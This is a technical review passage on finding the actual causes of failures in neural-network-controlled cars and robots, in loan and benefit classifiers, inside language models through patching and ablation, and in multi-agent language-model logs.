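An investigator who cannot verify a neural network unit by unit can treat it as a black box, run the whole system in a simulator and find which parts of its surroundings made it fail. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car on a track with obstacles. (A cyber-physical system is a machine controlled by software.) A neural network uses lidar images to set the car's acceleration and steering, and its task is to get the car to the end of the track without a collision. Another program first searches for a scene in which the car crashes. The method then removes obstacles and reruns the simulation to find a minimal group that still produces the crash.

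### Switching obstacles on and off

The causal model has two layers. The first has one variable per obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is removed. The second has a single outcome variable, which is 1 if the run ends in the same crash as the original run. The simulator replaces the equations between the layers, so finding the outcome for a given set of obstacles takes one simulated run.

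The function f(S) is 1 if the car crashes when only the obstacles in S are present, and 0 if it doesn't. A sufficient explanation is a set S with f(S) = 1 such that f is 0 for every proper subset of S. This is weaker than a sufficient reason for a log, because the other obstacles are absent instead of free to vary. An extra obstacle could make the car take a different path, so a set that produces the crash by itself may not produce it when other obstacles are present.

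The shape and width of the track have no switches, because obstacles can be removed from a scene but the track cannot. They keep their original values, so every explanation is relative to that track. The method also excludes obstacles that the car had not observed before it crashed, since they cannot have affected its steering. The tests still leave these obstacles in place, because the car may drive far enough to reach them once others are removed.

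Removing an obstacle is easy to define, but many inputs have no obvious neutral value. Programs often remove part of an image by painting it black, and a network trained on few images with black patches may react to the patches themselves. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the classifier's output to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An explanation method using this test would identify the irrelevant regions as necessary for the diagnosis.

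Researchers have tried filling the gaps in masked inputs with realistic content, retraining the network on such inputs, and changing its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues add a linear correction to the network's output scores, fitted so that its predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. This takes little computation and works even when the user cannot retrain the network, but the explanation describes the corrected classifier, not the original one. A driving simulator should largely avoid the problem, since removing an obstacle leaves a lidar image of an ordinary stretch of track.

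### Which crashes count as the same

Removing the second obstacle from one of Elimelech and colleagues' scenes leads to a different crash. If the outcome variable recorded only whether the car crashed, the remaining obstacles would seem to explain the original crash, although they do not reproduce it.

Users have to decide which failures count as the same. For the car, two crashes are the same if it hits the same obstacle. Comparing complete trajectories would be too strict, because removing almost any part of the scene shifts the car's path slightly. Hardly any smaller set of parts would reproduce the original run exactly.

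### Searching for a small set

The simplest algorithm tries every subset of the observed obstacles and returns the smallest subset that reproduces the crash. With n observed obstacles, this takes 2^n simulation runs.

A second algorithm first estimates which obstacles matter most:

1. It removes random groups of obstacles and records which removals prevent the original crash. It discards any group that contains a smaller successful one.
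2. It scores each obstacle by its degree of responsibility, based on the smallest remaining group that contains it.
3. Starting with no observed obstacles, it adds them back in order of responsibility until the crash returns.
4. Optionally, it tries every subset of the result to find a smaller set.

The researchers tested both algorithms on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator. The table gives medians for eight crashes per row.

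| Obstacles in the scene | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search with 100 samples | Runs, guided search with 200 samples | Size of explanation | Size without step 4 (100 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 3 | 9 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 3 | 9.5 |

In scenes with six obstacles, trying everything takes fewer runs than sampling. In the largest scenes, the ranking of obstacles from 100 samples is so poor that step 4 has to search a large set, and the guided search needs more runs than the exhaustive one. With 200 samples, it needs about a third as many. Skipping step 4 reduces the total to fewer than 110 runs, but makes the explanations two to three times as large as necessary. With step 4, the guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case, though all the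 crashes involved one controller on one shape of track.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

A set of obstacles that reproduces a crash does not necessarily show how to prevent it. A follow-up paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), separates these two goals. Sufficient explanations are used to reproduce failures. When failures are rare and engineers want more examples to study, they can keep the sufficient set of obstacles, vary everything else and rerun the car to see which new scenes also fail. To show how a crash could be prevented, the paper defines a necessary explanation as a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the original crash.

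In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but an engineer would learn little from this, so in their experiments the researchers do not allow the removal of the obstacle that the car hit.

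| Obstacles present | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| all | yes |
| only 3, 5 and 6 | yes |
| only 1, 5 and 6 | yes |
| all except 3 | yes |
| all except 1 and 3 | no |

For a finite log, the minimal repairs are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Only one direction of that relation holds here. A removal that takes at least one obstacle from every sufficient set prevents the crash, because any scene with the crash must contain a sufficient set. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 takes one obstacle from each of the two sets above. If there were no other sufficient sets, removing obstacle 5 alone would also prevent the crash.

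The other half fails because obstacles can also deflect the car. Removing some obstacles may prevent the crash even though a complete sufficient set remains, if another remaining obstacle steers the car away. Knowing every sufficient set is therefore enough to find a removal that works, but not always the smallest one. Künnemann (2017), in *Sufficient and necessary causation are dual*, had earlier set out an explicit relation between the two kinds of cause. He had noticed that definitions in computer security captured sufficient causes, while the Halpern–Pearl framework captured necessary ones.

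A necessary explanation uses no contingencies, since the simulator recomputes everything after the removal. But the removal prevents only the original crash, so the car may avoid obstacle 6 and hit another obstacle.

To find necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues reverse the guided search, removing the most responsible obstacles first until the crash disappears and then looking for a smaller set among those removed. They compared this with an exhaustive search on 1,500 crashes, using LiteRacer and a more realistic simulator, MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The guided search needed fewer runs in every setting. It needed up to 78% fewer in LiteRacer (97 instead of 447), but only 5% fewer in one MetaDrive setting (324 instead of 340), because the runs used for initial sampling offset most of those the ranking saved.

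### Finding a similar scene without the crash

Engineers usually want an explanation to lead to a concrete alternative, such as the same scene with one obstacle moved slightly. An earlier tool, DeCaF, looks for such alternatives directly (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026, *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*). It trains a simple model on passing and failing simulations, uses the model to search for a passing input close to the failing one, and confirms the result in the simulator.

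Their example is a car's automatic transmission, where the engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. DeCaF's alternative lowers the throttle during the first 7 seconds, increases the braking between about 17 and 33 seconds, and lowers the throttle again from about 36 seconds. This avoids the failure, but the last two changes cannot have helped because they come after the first 10 seconds. Yaacov and colleagues criticize such methods in general for including changes like these.

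Their own procedure uses a third of its simulation runs to find necessary explanations. It uses the rest to randomly move only the obstacles in those explanations. Of the scenes that pass, it keeps the one closest to the original. They compared it with DeCaF and with a baseline that randomly changes the original scene. In LiteRacer, their procedure and the random baseline always succeeded, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The table shows how often each method succeeded in MetaDrive on 100 crashes per track type, with 100 runs per crash.

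| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | Random changes | DeCaF |
|---|---|---|---|
| curved | 87% | 74% | 59% |
| straight | 74% | 38% | 27% |
| mixed | 80% | 60% | 54% |

Random changes are the stronger baseline here, since they beat DeCaF on every type of track. Ghazal and colleagues designed DeCaF for signals such as throttle and braking, not for obstacle positions. Necessary explanations beat random changes by a large margin on straight tracks and a moderate one on curved tracks. With 400 runs per crash, they still had the highest success rate in every MetaDrive setting, though it was not always 100%.

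They also led to smaller changes. With 400 runs, the resulting alternatives were closest to the original scene in 74 of 75 settings, counting only crashes where all three methods succeeded. The extra analysis took little time. For LiteRacer scenes with 19 obstacles, the procedure took 8 to 19 minutes on average, depending on the track. Random changes took about the same time, and DeCaF took 15 to 25 minutes. In MetaDrive, the procedure averaged 7 to 15 minutes, compared with 7 to 13 for random changes and 8 to 21 for DeCaF.

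### Inputs that depend on one another

One can remove an obstacle without affecting the others, but many inputs to neural networks depend on each other. A bank may give a network an applicant's expenses and cashflow, and changing the expenses can change the cashflow. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) therefore puts a structural causal model in front of the network. An intervention on one feature first changes the features that depend on it, and the network then evaluates the result. The method finds every minimal cause of the network's answer under Halpern's modified definition.

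In the paper's example, a network estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. With the exogenous variables fixed as they were for one applicant, the equations become:

| Feature | How it gets its value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| high income | fixed for this applicant | 1 |
| guarantor | fixed for this applicant | 0 |
| high expenses | = high income | 1 |
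| negative cashflow | = not (high expenses and not high income) | 1 |
| unsecured exposure | = not (negative cashflow and no guarantor) | 0 |

Some of these equations look odd because an exogenous variable can reverse the usual relationship for a particular person. The network gives this applicant a score of 0.66. If expenses had been low, no other feature would have changed and the score would have been 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause of the high-risk rating.

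Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only under a contingency. If cashflow had not been negative, the applicant would have had unsecured exposure, and the rating would still have been high risk. If unsecured exposure is held at its actual value of 0, removing the negative cashflow brings the score below 0.5. The sensors' misses in the robot with the override were causes in the same way.

### Testing many contingencies at once

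For each candidate cause, every other feature can either follow its equation or keep its actual value. When the candidate is negative cashflow, the other four features give 16 possible contingencies. Strobel and colleagues avoid testing them separately by leaving some of these choices open and calculating with ranges:

1. Reverse the candidate's value and mark all the other features as undecided. An undecided feature has a range that covers both its actual value and any values its equation could give.
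2. Calculate these ranges by replacing logic with arithmetic. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "a or b" becomes a + b − a × b. These formulas agree with the logic when a and b are 0 or 1.
3. Pass the ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain lower and upper bounds on its score, which are guaranteed to contain every possible score, as in network verification.
4. If both bounds are at least 0.5, no contingency in this group can change the rating, so discard the whole group. If both are below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, choose one undecided feature, split the group according to the two options for that feature, and repeat.

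For negative cashflow, only unsecured exposure can vary, and the first lower bound is below 0.5 while the upper bound is above it. The algorithm then splits on unsecured exposure, discarding the half in which unsecured exposure follows its equation and confirming the half in which it stays at 0. These three calculations cover all 16 contingencies.

The algorithm tries small candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, so every cause it returns is minimal. It also keeps searching for each cause's smallest contingency, which gives that cause's degree of responsibility.

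Each feature can be part of the cause, part of the contingency or neither, so n features allow up to 3^n combinations, or about 2.3 × 10^13 for 28 features. On artificial causal models with 28 features, the algorithm found all minimal causes in every test within the 180-second limit, taking a median of 34.5 seconds. With 30 features, a third of the tests ran out of time. Trying every combination worked only up to 20 features, where it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 for the new algorithm. The approximate search from *Searching for Actual Causes* was fastest with 10 features or fewer but ran out of time on most tests with 14 or more.

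The size of the network had little effect on how long the algorithm took. In tests with 10 features, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units raised the median time from 3.9 to 4.4 seconds. The algorithm splits on features instead of on the network's units, so it suits a large network with a few yes-or-no inputs but would not help with a camera image of many thousands of pixels.

A complete list of causes can also be hard to use. About 30% of the completed tests had at least 15 minimal causes, and 41% of all the causes contained more than eight features.

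### Causes that ignore the rules

Strobel and colleagues applied the method to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people in the United States buy food. They trained a network to predict which households' benefit decisions contain errors, so officials could choose which cases to review. The network uses 20 yes-or-no features. Ten come directly from the household's record, and federal rules determine the other ten from those ten. For example, a household counts as "elderly or disabled" if any member is elderly or disabled.

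Treating all 20 features as independent allows impossible households, such as one with an elderly member that does not count as "elderly or disabled". It also raised the median number of causes per flagged household from 23 to 50. When the researchers recalculated the dependent features for all 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9% no longer changed the network's decision, and the researchers call these spurious. Another 14.8% exactly matched causes found with the rules in place. At least 70% still changed the decision but included more features than necessary.

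A set is "spurious" here if changing its features would not have altered the decision. Such a set can still pass the main test in Halpern's definition, which lets an analyst hold all the other features at their actual values, as the independent version does. By the researchers' test, negative cashflow in the loan example would also be spurious, although their algorithm correctly returns it as a cause. Anyone who wants advice that works therefore still has to check whether a cause needs a contingency.

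The 14.9% figure comes from only 11 distinct household profiles, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. Their causal model omits factors such as income deductions and state waivers. The network was right for 62.8% of households, while always giving the more common answer would have been right for 60.3%. The causes explain why this network flagged a household, but they are poor evidence of why a benefit decision was wrong.

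### What blaming the scene leaves out

These methods work on networks that nobody can inspect, including those from outside suppliers, and they explain failures in terms of obstacles or expenses instead of thousands of certificates. But they depend on a simulator or causal model that someone else has to justify. Elimelech and colleagues assume that the scene alone determines the car's path, but on a real road, sensor noise can cause a crash in one run and not in the next. If the simulator does not reproduce a real crash, the search cannot begin.

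An obstacle is not at fault when a car hits it either. The car was supposed to avoid every obstacle, so removing two of them satisfies the specification without repairing the controller, much like removing the person from the braking robot's path. Suppose that robot fails to stop for a person carrying a large box, but stops when the box is removed from the scene. Its engineers learn which scenes to test and perhaps to add to the training data, but not whether the camera's network failed to recognise the person or the planner ignored a correct detection. Two controllers that behave identically in every simulated scene receive the same explanation, even if the error is in a different part of each.

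## Which internal parts of a network caused a failure

An investigator who can inspect a controller's network has an advantage over someone analysing a car or a pump, because the network's code and weights already form a structural causal model with every equation written out exactly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats language models this way, with the prompt as the exogenous variable and the internal values as endogenous variables. Gössler and colleagues' objection to hand-built causal models, that nothing guarantees they match the machine, does not apply to the network itself.

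Exact equations still do not settle which part to blame. A contract can state what the braking robot's camera should report, but a single unit in a network has no assigned function for a contract to describe. It may respond to several unrelated things, and many units may jointly represent one concept. The investigator must choose whether to treat units, layers, directions in the space of internal values, or attention heads (parts of a language model that move information from one word to another) as the components, and this choice can change the verdict. The investigator can also set a unit to any value, including values that no camera image would produce, and the equations will still give a result.

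### Patching, scrubbing and abstraction

Activation patching replaces an internal value with its value from another run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. A clean run on the original input records all the internal values. A corrupt run uses an input that lacks the feature of interest. In the third run, the researcher copies one part's value from one of these runs into the other and lets the rest of the network run normally. Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary, and putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient.

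A common test case is the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". If patching in an attention head's value from a sentence about other people lowers the model's preference for "Mary", that head contributes to the answer. Researchers can also ablate a part by replacing its value with zero, its average, or its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling).

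Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about many parts at once. The hypothesis specifies which input features each part responds to. If it claims that a head responds only to the first name, the researcher may replace the head's value with its value from any other sentence with the same first name. The researcher makes such replacements throughout the network. If the average error hardly changes, the hypothesis has probably left out nothing important for those inputs.

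Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network has to decide whether "x1 = x2" and "x3 = x4" are both true or both false. A candidate algorithm makes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether the results agree. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. Suppose x1, x2, x3 and x4 are all equal, so the answer is yes. The researcher then replaces the result of the first comparison with the result from a second example, where x1 and x2 differ. The algorithm now answers no. If the network works the same way, it should also answer no when the researcher copies over the corresponding internal values from the second example. Interchange intervention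 accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Researchers mostly use these methods to learn what a network does over many inputs, but an incident is a single run.

### Four conditions for a question about one incident

Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, applies Halpern's modified definition to robots controlled by large neural networks. The causal model covers the entire run. It includes the network's components at every step and a deterministic simulator that computes how each action changes the next observation. A question about an incident specifies the components to change, their new values, a contingency (other components frozen at their recorded values) and the outcome to check. Ko sets a condition on each:

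- **Components.** They may be at any step, since errors can build up over several steps.
- **New values.** Some sequence of observations must be able to produce them. Otherwise, the intervention may prevent the failure only by pushing the network into a state it never reaches.
- **Contingency.** The investigator must search for it in each incident, because a contingency fixed in advance may miss the backups that mattered.
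- **Outcome.** It must be whether the complete altered run still ends in the failure, since an action also has effects through the robot's surroundings.

Ko finds that none of the usual methods meets all four. The table includes activation steering, which shifts internal values in a chosen direction throughout a run.

| Method | Components changed | New values | Contingency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
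| activation patching | at one step | from another input | none, or chosen paths | the network's output at that step |
| causal scrubbing | at one step | resampled | set by the hypothesis | the error at that step |
| causal abstraction | at one step | from another input | averaged over inputs | a variable of the algorithm at that step |
| activation steering | at all steps | shifted | none | behaviour over the whole run |

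Ko also judges that every method in the table fails the condition on new values. That seems too strict for patching, because a value copied from another real input arose from some sequence of observations. That value may never arise in combination with the rest of the run, but the condition as worded does not cover combinations.

A toy robot shows why the conditions matter. It drives at 1 m/s towards a person 2 m away, and the incident is coming within 0.3 m of the person. Ten times a second, the robot computes its acceleration from three components:

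```
acceleration = −2 × h × (1 − s) + g
g = 4 × max(0, 1 − speed)
```

The hazard signal h is 1 while a person is in view, and it triggers braking. The suppressor s blocks braking during a task, and in this robot it is always 1. The drive g accelerates the robot whenever its speed falls below 1 m/s. In the recorded run, the speed never falls, so g stays at 0.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| none | breach at 1.7 s |
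| s = 0 at the first step only | breach 0.1 s later |
| s = 0 at every step | breach at 3.3 s |
| s = 0 at every step, g frozen at 0 | no breach |

Patching the suppressor at one step produces full braking, but the drive soon restores the lost speed. An investigator who checks only the next action would miss this. With the suppressor off throughout, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s, where the braking of 2 m/s² and the drive's 4 × (1 − speed) cancel out, and it still reaches the person. Freezing the drive as well lets the robot stop, so the suppressor is an actual cause under the contingency that the drive is frozen. The suppressor's degree of responsibility is 1/2 because the investigator also has to freeze one backup. If the investigator had to freeze ten backups, it would be 1/11.

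Other methods give different results. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from internal values, would show that h represents the person, but not why the robot failed to brake. Covering the person in the camera image does not change the robot's behavior, because the suppressor already blocks the braking.

Ko's verdict has the same weakness as the one on the braking robot with the override. Freezing the drive makes the robot slow down while its drive stays idle, which this policy would never do, and Ko accepts that such evidence is weaker. The drive is not a cause under the definition, because it was at 0 and any other value it can take would only push the robot forward. But Ko points out that a repair has to address both components. If an engineer fixed only the component that counts as a cause under the definition, the robot would reach the person at 3.3 s.

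Ko's workshop position paper includes no experiments on real robot networks and assumes a faithful simulator. Most of the evidence on how serious the obstacles are comes from studies of language models.

### Networks that compensate for damage

The toy robot's drive reacts through the outside world, but a network can also contain backups that act within a single pass. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another increased its effect to compensate. The paper raises the question of whether responsibility for the output belongs to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the parts that compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and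 it sometimes overcorrected.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model's margin is its score for the correct name minus its score for the other one. Removing three heads that help write the correct name reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact network, the margin fell by another 0.57.

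This freezing is the same operation as holding Billy's miss fixed in the rock-throwing story, and it reveals an effect that the backups had masked. The three heads are still not an actual cause of the answer, because the remaining margin of about 1.7 favours "Mary", so on average the answer stays the same.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate every other head twice, once with the three original heads in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that scored heads only in the intact network. They also prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part until something else fails. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests,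 but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues deny that backups switch on at all. In their account, the supposed backups are counterweights that already oppose another part in the intact network, and removing that part releases them. They test this by varying the size of the intervention. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. For the true statement, they call 3 a dose of +1, the midpoint 2 a dose of 0, and 1 a dose of −1. A backup that switched on after a loss would contribute a constant amount up to some point and then start to rise. A counterweight's contribution would follow a straight line:

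```
contribution = baseline + slope × dose     (with a negative slope)
```

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 parts that the intervention could affect followed such a line, and 52 of these had a negative slope. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. The result covers only one task, judging whether statements are true or false.

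Ablations are hard to compare because the same ablation can be a different dose on different prompts. Setting the neuron in the example to zero is a dose of −2, which overshoots the value for the false statement. On another pair of statements, setting it to zero could be a much smaller dose, so the same ablation can make a part look important on one prompt and unimportant on another.

Both accounts may be partly right. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the network compensated for the loss of ten heads by 0.97 points. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes 0.32 of those points to a reduction in existing opposition and 0.51 to other parts contributing more. It also finds compensation when some heads' weights are stored at very low precision, so self-repair is not just a side effect of setting values to zero.

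These experiments mainly explain correct answers. Ahmad and colleagues, for instance, kept only the statements that the models judged correctly. The experiments do not show how strongly backups would mask the cause of a wrong answer.

### Values the network would never produce

Patching can create an unrealistic state even if every value in it comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this geometrically. Suppose two internal values, a and b, always give a point (a, b) within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One run has a = 1 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 1. Copying a from the first run into the second gives a = b = 1, which lies outside the circle. With enough patches, the same happens for any region of natural values except a box aligned with the axes.

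Such a state can activate parts of the network that no real input activates. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a + b − 1.5) and triggers the brake when its output is positive. Within the circle, a + b never exceeds about 1.41, so the unit always outputs 0. In the patched run it outputs 0.5, and the robot brakes. An investigator would conclude that the low value of a caused the failure, although no real input could have made the robot brake through this unit.

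Grant and colleagues found that three popular intervention methods moved internal values away from their natural distribution. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because the shift does no harm to claims about the network's behaviour if it has no effect on later layers. It may still undermine claims about the layers in between. In what they call an initial step, they also trained alignment maps with a penalty on unnatural values. This reduced the problem in a model with 7 billion parameters without reducing accuracy.

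Whether a component appears to have caused a failure can depend on the value that replaces its activation during ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in pretrained language models, the results of zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely for the same neurons. Investigators who rely on one kind of ablation should therefore at least repeat the test with another.

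### Several explanations for one behaviour

An investigator who uses only realistic values may still find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to align them with the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

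As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not generally bring it down to one.

The evidence from language models conflicts on whether such differences matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. The tests can detect a real difference, since they correctly did so in small networks that the researchers trained to follow two different rules.

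By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different but defensible analytic choices produce circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* adds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. If networks are often unsure when they fail, a failure is less likely than other behavior to have a unique explanation.

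Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network, a pragmatic position that Méloux and colleagues describe. Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend a causal abstraction method against the charge that it activated dormant pathways. The reply works for an engineer who wants a repair and can test it on new inputs. It is less convincing for an investigator who has to state which component was at fault, because two explanations can predict the same behaviour but locate the fault in different components. A more practical remedy, from Bayat Makou and colleagues, is to extract the circuit several times and keep only the connections that appear in most of the results.

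### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction can also mislead when the alignment map is too flexible, because the map itself may perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that with an unrestricted map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves the same task, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

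Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible maps on untrained language models with random weights. On a version of the Mary-and-John task, the maps achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers measured this on examples they had not used to fit the maps, so the maps had not merely memorised their training examples. They acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee this generalisation to new examples, because it only shows that a perfect map exists.

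The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, a linear map fit almost perfectly only after the model was fully trained, so the fit depended on what the model had learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends linear maps by noting that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks do contain them. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not represented linearly. An investigator may miss such a concept by using only linear maps, but allowing any map can make a network appear to contain a braking rule when it has none.

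### The size of the search

Testing every circuit is impossible in a real model. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Even for networks with at most five units per hidden layer, Méloux and colleagues had to leave out circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. They cite theoretical results by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on how hard such searches are.

Practical methods therefore take shortcuts. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a method that removes connections with little measured effect, one at a time. When several connections can do the same job, small differences determine which ones it keeps, which helps explain why repeated searches return different circuits. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs, but someone has to supply the original set of heads. Verified circuits like those of Hadad and colleagues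 take even more computation to find.

Each test for an incident requires a complete simulated run, and Ko expects the search for a contingency to involve millions of internal components. Ko suggests using fast approximations to shortlist candidates. Checking the result is also difficult, because nobody knows the true cause of a fault that arose in training. Ko proposes planting faults with known causes and backups in robot networks and testing whether the methods find them. This test would not be very informative unless the planted faults resembled natural ones.

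### Why the part was faulty

Establishing that the toy robot's suppressor caused the breach would not explain why the suppressor is always on. In a trained robot, that depends on how the network was trained. The causal model of the incident treats the weights as constants, so no intervention in it can show why training produced them. A causal model of training would make the weights endogenous, with the training examples, their order and the random starting weights as exogenous variables.

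A but-for test in that model would remove some training examples, such as demonstrations in which a robot never interrupts a task, then retrain the network and replay the incident. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. The test can also miss redundant causes. If thousands of demonstrations teach the same behavior, removing any one of them changes nothing, just as correcting one sensor does not help when the planner needs both.

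Comparing versions of a model takes fewer resources and can at least narrow down the stage of training at which a behaviour arose. Ahmad and colleagues examined their four models before instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The counterweights already responded in the same way, so instruction training did not create them. Bayat Makou and colleagues connected a network's parts to its training data more directly. They found larger circuits for words that were rare in the data than for common words, but no reliable evidence that the network processed rare words differently. Neither study identified the examples that taught a network a particular behaviour.

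The two kinds of cause need different repairs. Editing the suppressor and the drive could fix the robot that had the accident, but a successor trained on the same demonstrations might develop the same fault. Changing the demonstrations might protect the successor, but robots already in use would benefit only if someone retrained them, and Ko warns that retraining may not remove the fault.

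## Which step or agent caused a failure in a language-model system

Many developers who build on a language model cannot inspect the values it computes internally, so after a failure they work from a log of messages and actions. The model usually runs as an agent, a program in which it repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, and then reads the result. Several agents with different roles may share a task and send each other messages. Developers therefore look for the agents and steps that caused the failure.

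### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of such a failure with a version of the but-for test. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it turns failure into success:

```
D(i, t) = 1  if Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with the action at step t corrected) = 0
D(i, t) = 0  otherwise
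```

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

Which error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps as recorded and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". If that means the later agents make no more mistakes, the first mistake in the log is decisive whenever the task was still achievable, because correcting it also corrects everything after it. If the later agents instead respond as they normally would, a log with two independent fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because correcting only one of them is not enough, just as correcting one sensor does not help when the braking robot's planner needs both.

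Even when a log shows a clear chain of events, it can be hard to tell which step caused the failure. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents asked to estimate someone's earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly fails to find the prices. A validation agent then assumes a price, and the final answer is wrong. The paper places the decisive error at the assumption, although better searching would also have helped. A contract that stated what the validation agent must do when data is missing would give a firmer basis for blaming that agent.

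### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks are questions that require web searches and other tools. Of the logs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled, and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and discussed those until they agreed. They did not test corrections by rerunning the systems, so the labels record what the experts believe a correction would have achieved.

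The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to find the same agents and steps. It identified agents best when it read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It identified steps best when it judged one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful when their results were combined across logs, since all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One.

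Newer methods do much better by giving the model a structure to reason with. CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, introduced, works in three stages:

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks and draws a graph of which steps and agents influence which others.
2. It writes down what a correct result for each subtask would look like, then works backwards from the end of the log to find subtasks, agents and steps that fall short.
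3. It drops suspects that merely passed on an earlier error, and errors that later steps repaired.

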